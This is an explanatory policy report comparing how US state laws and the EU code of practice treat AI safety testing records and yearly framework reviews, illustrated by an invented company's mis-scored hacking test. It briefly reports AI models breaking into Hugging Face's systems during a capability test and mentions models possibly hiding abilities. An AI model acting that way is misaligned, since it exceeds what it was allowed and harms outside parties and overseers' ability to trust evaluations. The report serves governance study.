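# Safety Testing Records and Annual Safety Reviews for Frontier AI: What They Can and Cannot Show Regulators

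## What are safety testing records and annual safety reviews for?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Before a company releases one, its staff usually run safety tests, which measure whether the model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to misbehave, or whether its safeguards hold. A testing record is the preserved evidence of which test the staff ran, how, on which version of the model, and with what results. An annual safety review is a company's yearly check of its safety framework, the written rules by which it assesses and limits severe risks. Laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a code of practice in the European Union, now call for some form of one or both, so that a regulator can find out afterwards whether a company did what it said it would.

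*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found four duties common to all of them: write a safety framework, assess the risks, reduce them, and publish the framework. These shared duties do not include keeping the evidence.

### What developers test for, and who holds the results

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) gives a fair idea of what safety testing records cover. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and whether it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. It also tested the model's hacking skills, its ability to speed up AI research, its tendency to act in ways nobody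 intended, and the safeguards that block harmful requests. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached the lower of the two weapons levels but not the higher. Three weeks later, the summary in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) covered the same topics, again largely as judgements.

An outsider can read such a judgement but can rarely redo the work behind it. The tests happen before release, on the company's own computers, sometimes on versions of a model that the public never gets. Some of the detail would also help an attacker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies already withhold their detailed scenarios for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse for this reason, and accepts that much of this material should stay confidential. Disclosure has been limited even where secrecy has no such justification.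 According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a 2024 index of 14 major developers gave them average scores of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they did to reduce them.

### One test, from the laboratory to the regulator

Suppose a company called Larkfield wants to know whether its new model, L4, can break into computer networks. (The company, model and numbers are invented.) Under Larkfield's framework, the company must add safeguards before release if a model breaks into at least half of a set of practice networks. The staff build 40 practice networks and give L4 five attempts at each, for a total of 200 runs. A network counts as broken into if any of the five attempts succeeds.

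Each run leaves a **transcript**, the full log of what the model received, wrote and did. Transcripts are the most detailed evidence about the test, but they show only what L4 did with the prompts and tools it got, not what it would have done with better tools or fifty attempts. Testers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and poor results from weak elicitation look just like poor results from a weak model. The transcripts also show that the practice server crashed during every attempt on four of the networks, so L4 was never fairly tested on them.

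In the results file, a script marks each run as a success or a failure. L4 broke into 18 of the 40 networks, or 45%, which is below the threshold. But the script counted four networks whose servers crashed as failures. Without them, the score is 18 out of 36, exactly half, and Larkfield must add the extra safeguards. Nobody lied, but the file has no column for crashed servers, and someone who has only the file can't tell that one was needed.

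**The decision to release.** Larkfield's managers get a memo with a dozen test results, one of which reads "cyber: 45%, below threshold". The memo leaves out how the script produced the number, that an engineer noticed the crashes and mentioned them in a chat message, and that the staff tested a version of L4 two weeks older than the one about to go on sale. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early, so written reasons for the decision would be very useful at this stage.

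**The public summary.** Larkfield's transparency report, the public document released with a new model, has one sentence on cyber risk, which says that L4 remains below the company's threshold. It omits the number behind that conclusion. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide summaries of their risk assessments and the results, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but must keep the redacted text for five years. That rule applies to text removed from a published document, so it does not cover Larkfield's 200 transcripts, which were never in the report.

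Real companies often publish much more than a sentence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its case about misbehaving models into numbered claims and lists ways the case could be wrong, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. A reader can follow and challenge that reasoning but can't as easily check the tests it relies on.

Some months later, Larkfield carries out the yearly review of its framework. The reviewers ask whether "half of the practice networks" is still a sensible threshold, and they can answer that without looking at any files from the L4 test.

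**The outside audit.** An auditor with a list of requirements reads the framework, the memo and the results file, and interviews staff. Larkfield ran the test and the file shows 45%, so the auditor concludes that the release followed the rule. The conclusion is wrong because, on a fair count, L4 reached the line, and it is on sale without the safeguards that the rule requires. If the transcripts survive and the auditor reads a random 20 of the 200, there is about an 89% chance that at least one comes from a crashed server. This check is impossible if Larkfield deleted the transcripts after the release.

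The regulator sees only the public sentence and perhaps the auditor's conclusion. Some loss of detail is unavoidable, since no official will read 200 transcripts for every test of every model. The reason to keep the record is that somebody can trace a number back to the original evidence when it looks wrong.

### Five things that are easy to confuse

| Term | Who produces it | What it is | In the Larkfield case |
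|---|---|---|---|
| Testing record | The developer | The preserved evidence of a safety test | Transcripts, results file, settings, model version |
| Transparency report | The developer | A public document that summarises the risk assessments for a new model | The sentence about cyber risk |
| Annual review | The developer | A yearly check of the safety framework and, in some regimes, of whether the company followed it | The discussion of whether "half" is the right line |
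| Third-party evaluation | An outside body | A test of the model | An outside laboratory tries L4 on practice networks of its own |
| Third-party audit | An outside body | An examination of whether the company met stated requirements, using its records, staff and systems | The auditor with the results file |

Evaluation and audit are the terms people most often confuse. CSIS's comparison switches between the two words when discussing the same clauses of the state bills. The difference matters because an evaluator studies a model, while an auditor studies a company. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on those evaluations. Such an evaluator produces new evidence independent of the developer's filing, but needs the developer's cooperation to do so. Testers told Axios for *The people testing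 AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they sometimes had days where they used to have weeks, and that they often shared one connection with a usage cap. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), outside evaluators usually work through the owner's interface instead of getting the model itself, so they have to hand their test questions to the company whose model they are testing.

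The term "third-party" is also ambiguous. Bommasani and colleagues reserve it for people with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer, and count hired contractors as second parties. Much of what companies describe as external testing would not be third-party testing under that definition.

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing in their full sense, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist. The closest examples they cited were a few early cases, such as a review by the testing organisation METR of an Anthropic risk report, which they placed on the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Illinois now requires outside audits, while California and New York leave them optional.

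It is also easy to confuse two things an annual review can assess: whether the framework is good enough for the risk (adequacy) and whether the company followed it (adherence). Larkfield's reviewers looked only at adequacy, and the auditor only at adherence. A company can do well on one and badly on the other, because it can follow a weak rule faithfully or break a strict one.

### "Trust but verify"

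The reasoning behind the American state laws traces back to September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, and asked a group of scholars for advice. Bommasani and colleagues published their advice in June 2025 and called their approach "trust but verify".

The scholars argue that the state should make companies disclose what they know about their own models and should draw on that knowledge when it writes rules. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and a regulator who ignored that knowledge would write bad rules. But companies also have money at stake, and the scholars point to tobacco companies, which paid for public statements that stressed doubt while their internal research confirmed that smoking was harmful. Much of the evidence came out only through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement worth an estimated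 $200 billion to $240 billion in its first 25 years. Oil companies, similarly, modelled global warming with fair accuracy but told the public that the science was uncertain. The scholars conclude that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient, because a company can publish a great deal and still mislead, so someone independent has to be able to check. They say they are not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

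The history of tobacco makes a good case for preserving internal evidence, but it is a weaker guide to how useful that evidence will be. By 1954 a study had found a death rate 52% higher among smokers, so a regulator who saw the industry's files would have known how to interpret them. AI testing has no evidence as solid as that. Bommasani and colleagues themselves call current evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc", so even an honest and complete file may leave a regulator unsure what it shows.

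A year after SB 53 became law in September 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying it out. *Trust but Verify* describes a system in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. It justifies this approach by what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong policy, while late ones may leave people exposed. A law that mainly generates evidence is meant to ease this dilemma by letting the state learn before it commits to a policy.

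Critics accept the plan but doubt its second half. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will rest on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. The bill's history lends this some support, since an earlier version required independent audits from 2030 and legislators removed the requirement to meet opposition. That leaves a ban on materially false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million, which helps only if somebody can show that a statement was false. The Carnegie report also says that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

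On November 18, 2026, eight days after the Carnegie report, the Governor of California announced recommendations for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If these proposals became law, companies would lose some of the freedom SB 53 gave them to choose their methods.

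### Three uses for preserved evidence

Supporters of record-keeping have three uses in mind, and each draws on different papers.

One use of these records is to check past conduct. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a government that can see clearly what a developer did can assign its limited enforcement staff to the right cases. An investigator looking into Larkfield would want the release memo, the dates, the model version and the text of the framework as it stood that week.

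Another use is reconstructing failures, which takes transcripts and system logs. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. Hugging Face could see the break-in, but OpenAI held the records that could explain it. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a comment in the journal Science, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing such incidents that summer, but observes that nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

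The remaining use is to inform later rules, which is the most important use in the Carnegie paper. A legislator who wants to set a standard for hacking tests needs roughly comparable results from several companies. Larkfield's 45% result on 40 home-made networks may be of little help, however carefully the company filed it.

### A followed procedure and a safe model

Suppose the servers had not crashed, the staff had tested the right version, L4 had broken 18 of 40 sound networks, and the auditor had read all 200 transcripts. The record would then show that Larkfield followed its procedure, but not that L4 is safe.

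Part of the gap comes from the limits of the tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. The gap also comes partly from what the company chose to examine. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole company's risk from one component. L4 might do damage inside Larkfield before any release, or a thief might copy it, and tests on the 40 practice networks measure neither risk. The threshold may also be in the wrong place, since Larkfield itself chose "half of the networks".

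Risk judgements also change when events reveal something the tests did not. In its September system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. An inspector who had confirmed that the company followed every step of its earlier assessment would have had no warning of that change.

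The public has long tended to believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise less than that. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audits could open the same "expectations gap". Safety testing records are much stronger evidence of a dangerous capability or a broken rule than of the absence of either. A transcript in which L4 breaks into a network proves that it can, and a release memo dated before the test proves that Larkfield broke its own rule. L4's failure to break into 22 networks shows only that it failed with those tools, in five attempts.

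## Which testing records must developers keep?

None of the three state laws on frontier AI requires a developer to keep the evidence of its safety tests. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required this, as would the first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the state replaced about three months after the governor signed it. The EU's code of practice requires more than either, but only of companies that sign it. Small differences in wording determine whether Larkfield, the invented company whose hacking test went wrong, could lawfully delete its 200 transcripts.

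### The clause in SB 1047

The idea of requiring developers to keep testing records first appears in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, which both houses passed in late August 2024. The bill applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before releasing such a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. The developer then had to record the tests and results behind that assessment in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep those records for as long as the model was publicly available, plus five years.

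To meet the standard "replicate the testing procedure", records must be fairly detailed. For Larkfield, the file would have to include the 40 practice networks or instructions for building them, the prompts and tools that L4 received, the rule of five attempts per network, and the script that marked each attempt. An outsider who read the script could see that it had no way to mark a crashed server.

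But the clause did not clearly require transcripts. "Test results" could mean the full logs or just the final figure of 45%, and a company could argue that the test procedure and a score were enough. If an outsider then followed the procedure and the servers stayed up, the score would be different, and nothing in the file would explain why. The bill also did not require developers to keep the version of the model they had tested, so a third party might recreate the test perfectly but not have that model to run it on.

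The duty to record applied "as and when reasonably possible", a phrase the bill did not define. A strict reading would require staff to take notes during the test, while a lenient one would let them write the records after a rushed release, even though the bill listed recording among the things a developer must do before release.

The bill was also vague about who the "third parties" were. Elsewhere it clearly gave the Attorney General access to the unredacted safety protocol and the unredacted audit report, and it required operators of large computing clusters to keep certain records for seven years and provide them on request. It included no such right of access to the test records. An outside auditor, required every year from 2026, would still have seen them regularly, because the auditor was to get whatever unredacted material the audit needed. A court could also have considered the quality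 of a developer's documentation when deciding whether the developer had used reasonable care, so keeping sparse records carried some legal risk.

### New York's version, and its repeal

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the Governor signed in December 2025 contained almost the same sentence. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* preserves the text. A large developer had to record its tests and results, again "as and when reasonably possible" and in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. It had to keep this information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

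California's SB 1047 covered the tests behind a single assessment of critical harm, while New York's RAISE Act covered the tests behind any assessment that the law or the company's own safety protocol required. If Larkfield's protocol required a yearly test of whether L4 deceives its users, Larkfield would have had to keep the records of that test too. The RAISE Act also required the company to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol with the date of every revision. An investigator would need this to know which version applied on the day of a release.

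The clause was also weaker because this version of the law had no yearly auditor. Developers had to keep test records good enough for third parties to use, but the section gave nobody a right to see them. The Attorney General and the state's homeland security division could ask for the protocol.

The Governor signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed by Governor* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the entire old article with a new one that has no replication duty. The only retention duty in the final statute, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), applies when a company removes sensitive information from a document that the law requires it to publish. The company must then keep the unredacted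 information for five years.

The new article will let New Yorkers read more about safety tests than the old section would have. The old section made companies publish their protocols but not their test results. Under the new article, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results with every new model, and must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models. However, an investigator who doubts the published summaries may have fewer records to check them against.

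How much a company must keep depends on what it chose to write, so the duty is heavier for a company that drafts a full account than for one that drafts a vague one. Larkfield removed nothing from its one public sentence on cyber risk, so it has nothing to keep. If its staff had written three pages about the practice networks and blacked them out before publication, Larkfield would have had to keep all three. The statute also does not specify when the five-year retention period begins. If it begins at publication, a company that sells a model for six years could discard the text while the model is still on sale.

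New York could still require more of developers. The office that runs the law can adopt rules to implement it and may consider additional "reporting or publication requirements". The listed examples don't include record-keeping, so it is unclear whether the office could restore anything like the old duty on its own.

### Eight days in March

The old text seems to have been in force for just over a week before the Governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. It was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which Counsel Stack's copy lists as March 19.

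One section of the amendment took effect immediately and moved the start of the original act to January 1, 2027. The section that repeals the old article takes effect that same day. Read together, the texts made the replication duty law on March 19, suspended it on March 27, and will repeal it on the day it would otherwise have come back. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force* (2026) lists the act as "in grace period" from March 19, which supports the view that the law had formally started but also suggests that companies did not yet have to act on it.

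A developer that released a new frontier model during those eight days may therefore have had a legal duty to record its tests, though that duty seems to have little practical effect now. Commentary written between December 2025 and March 2026 is a more practical problem, because it describes the replication duty as New York law and much of it is still online. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that, as of November 2026, the replacement was still due to start on January 1 and the state had opened registration for large developers.

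### Why New York dropped the duty

The legal texts do not name anyone who argued for or against the clause. The amendment's closing findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" and timely incident reports, but do not mention test records. Any explanation therefore has to come from comparing the two versions and is partly guesswork.

The simplest explanation for why New York dropped the replication duty is that it wanted to match California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes California, New York and Illinois as using "the same core regulatory template". New York's new section follows California's SB 53 almost paragraph by paragraph, and its rule on redactions is nearly identical. SB 53 had no clause on test records. On this account, New York could have dropped the duty along with the rest of the old article without anyone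 objecting to it in particular.

The two versions also punish different things. The old article banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and test records would have been obvious evidence in any dispute about that risk. The new article drops this ban and requires companies to follow their own frameworks and not to make false or misleading statements about them. Checking whether Larkfield followed its own rule about "half of the practice networks" still means looking at the test. The drafters may have thought that a law of this kind had less need for test records, which would have been poor reasoning.

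Secrecy is a weak reason to oppose such a duty. Some details of weapons tests do need to stay confidential, but the clause required companies to keep the information, not to publish it, and a company that has just run the test already has it. Cost is a better objection. A developer would have to protect the file for years after withdrawing the model, and anyone replicating an old test may need the old software as well as the paperwork.

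### What California and Illinois require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. Its main section, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, contains the same five-year rule for redacted information but does not require developers to keep test records.

A company could accidentally take on a duty to keep testing records. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, so a developer that commits in its framework to storing every transcript for ten years must do so. Nothing requires it to make that commitment. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and internal governance, but record-keeping is not one of them. New York and Illinois use the same ten subjects.

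The ban on false statements gives companies another reason to keep good records, since it exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company accused of misleading the public about a test would want records showing what its staff knew at the time. This incentive is weaker for a company that suspects its tests were sloppy. It might feel safer deleting the transcripts, which the section does not clearly forbid.

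Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. It repeats the rule on redactions and adds the report of the yearly outside audit to the records developers must keep. The developer must keep an unredacted copy "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Taken literally, "a frontier model" means any frontier model, so the five years begin only when the company has none on the market, which may never happen if the company is successful.

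The audits start in 2028. A developer may forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove any material. The auditor's report must describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, but it need not reproduce that information. An auditor might therefore read 20 transcripts on Larkfield's premises and leave with none of them. If Larkfield later deletes its own copies, the record will show that the auditor read transcripts, but not what was in them.

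Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to prepare for the audit by documenting their internal controls, such as how staff escalate safety incidents and how the company changes its framework. These documents would help an auditor work out who was responsible for the L4 decision, but they would not show that the servers had crashed.

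Illinois also wants the public summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This format makes summaries from several companies easier to compare, but it adds no information that would help anyone verify a result reported only as "below threshold".

### The EU Model Report

In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), has the company send a detailed report to the regulator around the time of release, instead of relying on the company to have a file ready if somebody asks. The document is called a Model Report, and the regulator is the AI Office, a part of the Commission.

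Measure 7.3 of the Code requires the report to include all safety test results relevant to understanding the model's "systemic risks", the EU's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. The company must describe the tasks in each test, how it ran and scored them, and how it drew out the model's full abilities. It must also compare the scores with those of people, where that makes sense, and across model versions and test settings. The report must state what access and resources the testers had.

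Under Measure 7.2, the company must also use the report to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used. It must describe the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to release the model. Larkfield's managers approved L4 on a one-line summary of the test. For a Model Report, somebody would have had to write down how the script treated a failed attempt and which version of L4 the staff had tested. That might have revealed the problem, although a careless author could describe the scoring without realising that the crashes had affected it.

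**Random samples.** Along with a description of each relevant test, the Code requires the company to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can form its own view. These can be complete transcripts, which the Code calls "trajectories". The company must also provide any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

Five random transcripts can easily miss a problem. In the Larkfield test, 20 of the 200 runs took place on crashed servers, and five random transcripts have about a 41% chance of including at least one of those runs. The AI Office would need 27 transcripts to raise the chance to 95%. If L4 did something alarming in a single run, five transcripts would include that run only 2.5% of the time. The company must hand over such a transcript anyway if it matters to the risk, but it can do so only if it has noticed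 the behavior. The company also draws the samples itself, and Measure 7.3 does not specify how the company should prove that they are random.

The AI Office can ask for more, and the company must then supply "a sufficiently large number" of further samples. This power is probably the strongest protection for raw transcripts in any of these texts, because a company that has deleted them cannot comply. But Measure 7.3 does not say how long after release the AI Office can make the request, so it is unclear how long the company must be able to supply the samples.

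**Delivery and updates.** The company must give the AI Office the report by the time it puts the model on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. For its most capable models, it must provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. It must also update the report when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as an incident, a near miss or a better test method that casts doubt on the old results. Each update includes a version number, a date and a list of what changed and why, so the AI Office collects a history of the company's reasoning that the company cannot change unnoticed. Smaller companies may provide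 less detail.

### Ten years for test descriptions, five for incidents

Measure 10.1 requires a signatory to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how the model fits into larger AI systems, its safety tests and their results, and its safeguards. The signatory must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and give it to the AI Office on request. If Larkfield put L4 on sale in January 2027 and withdrew it three years later, New York's old rule would have required it to keep the test information until January 2035, while Measure 10.1 would require it to keep its documentation until at least January 2037.

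However, the company only has to keep a *detailed description* of the tests, not the evidence they produced. Larkfield could write ten careful pages about the practice networks, store them for a decade and delete the transcripts once it no longer expected a request for samples.

It is less clear how long developers must keep records of their decisions. After the sentence about ten years, Measure 10.1 adds that signatories will also "keep track of" their processes and key decisions on risk, so that they can show they followed the Code. They need not store this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. The ten-year period might not apply to these records, which would include the memo on which Larkfield's managers based the release, but a cautious company will assume that it does.

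The Code also contains something close to New York's replication standard, though not as a rule about retention. Under the Code, safety tests should be reproducible, meaning that the same inputs, code and conditions give consistent results, so that other researchers can check them. A company can demonstrate this, for example, by having independent third parties reproduce the results or by securely giving the AI Office enough test data, code, methods and details of the computing environment. This is stricter in one way than New York's wording, which required only that outsiders could repeat the procedure, not that they get a similar result. But a company can also demonstrate reproducibility in other ways, including by using publicly available tools, so the Code does not guarantee that a complete replication file exists for any given test.

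Under Measure 9.4, a signatory must keep all relevant information it gathers on a serious incident for at least five years from the date of the documentation or of the incident, whichever is later. Under Measure 9.2, this information includes the chain of events, the harm, the model's role, and a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. New York and Illinois ask for much less in an incident report. Their reporting systems cover the date, why the event qualifies, a short, plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model.

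### Who has to follow the European rules

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the Model Report. Neither Meta nor DeepSeek is on the list. The safety chapter has no practical effect on many of the smaller signatories because it applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

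The EU's AI Act is binding even on companies that stay outside the Code. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. According to the wording in SpringLex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, this documentation must include the testing process and the results of the model's evaluation. The official summary in the European Commission's *Article 53* adds that providers must make the documentation available to the authorities.

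For models with systemic risk, an annex to the Act also requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations (Prighter, *Annex XI*). Where applicable, the provider must describe its adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. This passage does not mention transcripts or random samples.

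The EU Artificial Intelligence Act also sets a ten-year period, but for a different party. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU needs an authorised representative inside it, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market and make it available to the AI Office and national authorities. The representative must keep this copy, including the test documentation, even if the provider never signed the Code. A provider that hasn't signed isn't bound by the Code's specific demands for samples and for reasons behind the release, but it has to satisfy the AI Office in some other way.

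The table compares the duties. Its "who can see it" column covers only the access that these clauses grant, not access through lawsuits or investigations.

| Text | What the company keeps | Level of detail | For how long | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Tests and results behind the assessment of critical harm | Enough for third parties to replicate the procedure | While the model is available, plus 5 years | The yearly auditor |
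| RAISE Act, New York, first version (replaced) | Tests and results from any required assessment | Enough for third parties to replicate the procedure | While the model is deployed, plus 5 years | Nobody named |
| RAISE Act, final version (from January 1, 2027) | Information redacted from published documents | Whatever the company wrote and removed | 5 years | Nobody named |
| SB 53, California (in force) | Information redacted from published documents | Whatever the company wrote and removed | 5 years | Nobody named |
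| SB 315, Illinois (audits from 2028) | Information redacted from published documents | Whatever the company wrote and removed | 5 years | The yearly auditor |
| SB 315, Illinois (audits from 2028) | The audit report | Full, unredacted report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | State and public, with redactions |
| EU AI Act (binding) | Technical documentation, including tests and results | Detailed description for systemic-risk models | 10 years, for the representative of a non-EU provider | AI Office and national authorities |
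| EU Code, Measure 7.3 (signatories) | Model Report | All relevant results, methods and at least five random samples per test | No period stated; the AI Office receives a copy | AI Office |
| EU Code, Measure 10.1 (signatories) | Documentation of tests and safeguards | Detailed description | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market | AI Office, on request |
| EU Code, Measure 9.4 (signatories) | Information on serious incidents | Chain of events, root cause, inputs and outputs | At least 5 years | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, through incident reports |

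## What does a yearly safety review have to examine?

Stored test files help a regulator only if somebody goes back to them, and the yearly review is the main time a company must look back under these rules. In California and New York, the review has to cover only the wording of the company's safety framework, so the company can complete it without opening the test files. Under the EU's code, the review also covers what the company did.

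### One sentence in California and New York

California's SB 53, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large frontier developer to "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year. The New York text on the State Senate's site uses the same words and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither section specifies what the reviewers must examine, who they should be, or whether they must write anything down, and neither requires the company to send the result to anyone.

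A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. If the reviewers change nothing, the company need not publish anything, so a regulator can't tell how thorough the review was or whether it happened.

The timing is also loose, because "at least once per year" could mean once in each calendar year. On that reading, a company could hold one review in January 2027 and the next in December 2028, 23 months later.

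Both laws hold a company to its own published framework, so a company can bind itself to more than they require. The framework must describe how the company revisits and updates it, including any criteria that trigger an update. A developer that commits in its framework to a written review every six months must therefore produce one that often. Illinois, which uses the same template, will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028, so an auditor will at least ask about the company's conduct there.

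### What the EU code adds

Measure 1.3 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a "Framework assessment" every 12 months, counting from the day the company puts its model on the market. The company must do the assessment sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or the company's compliance with it. Examples include a serious incident or near miss, a planned change in how the company develops models, and a safeguard that has become less effective. An incident involving another company's similar model can count.

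The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. To assess adequacy, the company must ask whether its processes suit the risks from its models, both as it develops and sells them now and as it expects to over the next 12 months. To assess adherence, it must list every time it has not followed the framework since the last assessment, explain why, and set out what it needs to do to comply. If further breaches are a risk, it must also make a plan to fix the problem.

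The framework must estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, so a reviewer assessing the framework's adequacy can compare last year's estimate with what happened. If the company's models keep reaching higher risk levels sooner than it forecast, it has good reason to widen its safety margins. Under the Code, those margins should take into account, among other things, the historical accuracy of similar assessments.

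### Larkfield's review under each rule

Suppose Larkfield put L4 on sale in January 2027 and reviews its framework a year later. Three managers meet for an afternoon, discuss whether "half of the practice networks" is still a sensible threshold, and decide that it is. This satisfies the California rule's review clause, and the state receives nothing from the review.

If they lower the threshold to 40% instead, Larkfield must publish the new figure and explain it. An official who reads the explanation still won't learn that L4 would fail the new threshold even on its uncorrected score of 45%, because Larkfield's public sentence about L4 gave no number.

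The EU rule also requires the managers to look for breaches. In the release memo, they find that staff tested a version of L4 two weeks older than the one on sale, which is a breach if the framework promises tests of the final version. They also find the engineer's chat message about the crashed servers, and a recount gives 18 networks out of 36. The assessment must then record that Larkfield released L4 without the safeguards its own rule required, that the script had no way to mark a crashed server, and what the company will do about it.

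But all this depends on how thoroughly the managers check, and Measure 1.3 does not specify how many past decisions they must examine. If they recheck three of the dozen test results in the memo, the hacking test has a one-in-four chance of being among them. They could also ask each team leader whether the team broke any rules. The leaders would honestly answer no, because nobody at Larkfield realised that the release had broken one, and the assessment would read "no instances".

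Even a truthful list of breaches would not automatically reach the regulator. Under Measure 1.4, the company must give the AI Office its unredacted framework, and any update, within five business days of approving it, but the measure does not mention the assessment that led to the update. The AI Office would have to ask for evidence that the company followed the Code. It has been able to back such requests with enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

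In Larkfield's case, the AI Office should learn of the recount another way. The recount undermines the company's argument that L4 was safe enough to release, so Larkfield would have to correct its Model Report and send the office the new version.

| What the reviewers conclude | What a regulator receives in California or New York | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| The framework is fine and the company followed it | Nothing | Nothing, unless it asks for evidence |
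| The threshold should be 40% | The published framework and a justification, within 30 days | The unredacted framework and a list of changes, within five business days |
| L4 reached the threshold and went on sale without the safeguards | Nothing from the review | A corrected Model Report, and evidence about the breach if it asks |

The EU rule also gives a company a reason not to look for breaches, because any breach its reviewers record becomes evidence against it. An assessment that lists two minor breaches and explains how the reviewers found them may therefore be a better sign than one that reports no breaches and doesn't say how the reviewers checked.

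### Reports every three and six months

Some duties come up more often than the yearly review. In the EU, for example, companies must update their Model Reports every six months. A company may skip an update if it will release a more capable model within a month, which makes sense because the new model needs its own report.

The update has to rest on a full risk assessment, but the company doesn't have to repeat any part that still holds. The assessment covers the model, not the framework. In July 2027, Larkfield might have to reassess L4 against "half of the practice networks", but no one would have to ask whether half was still the right threshold.

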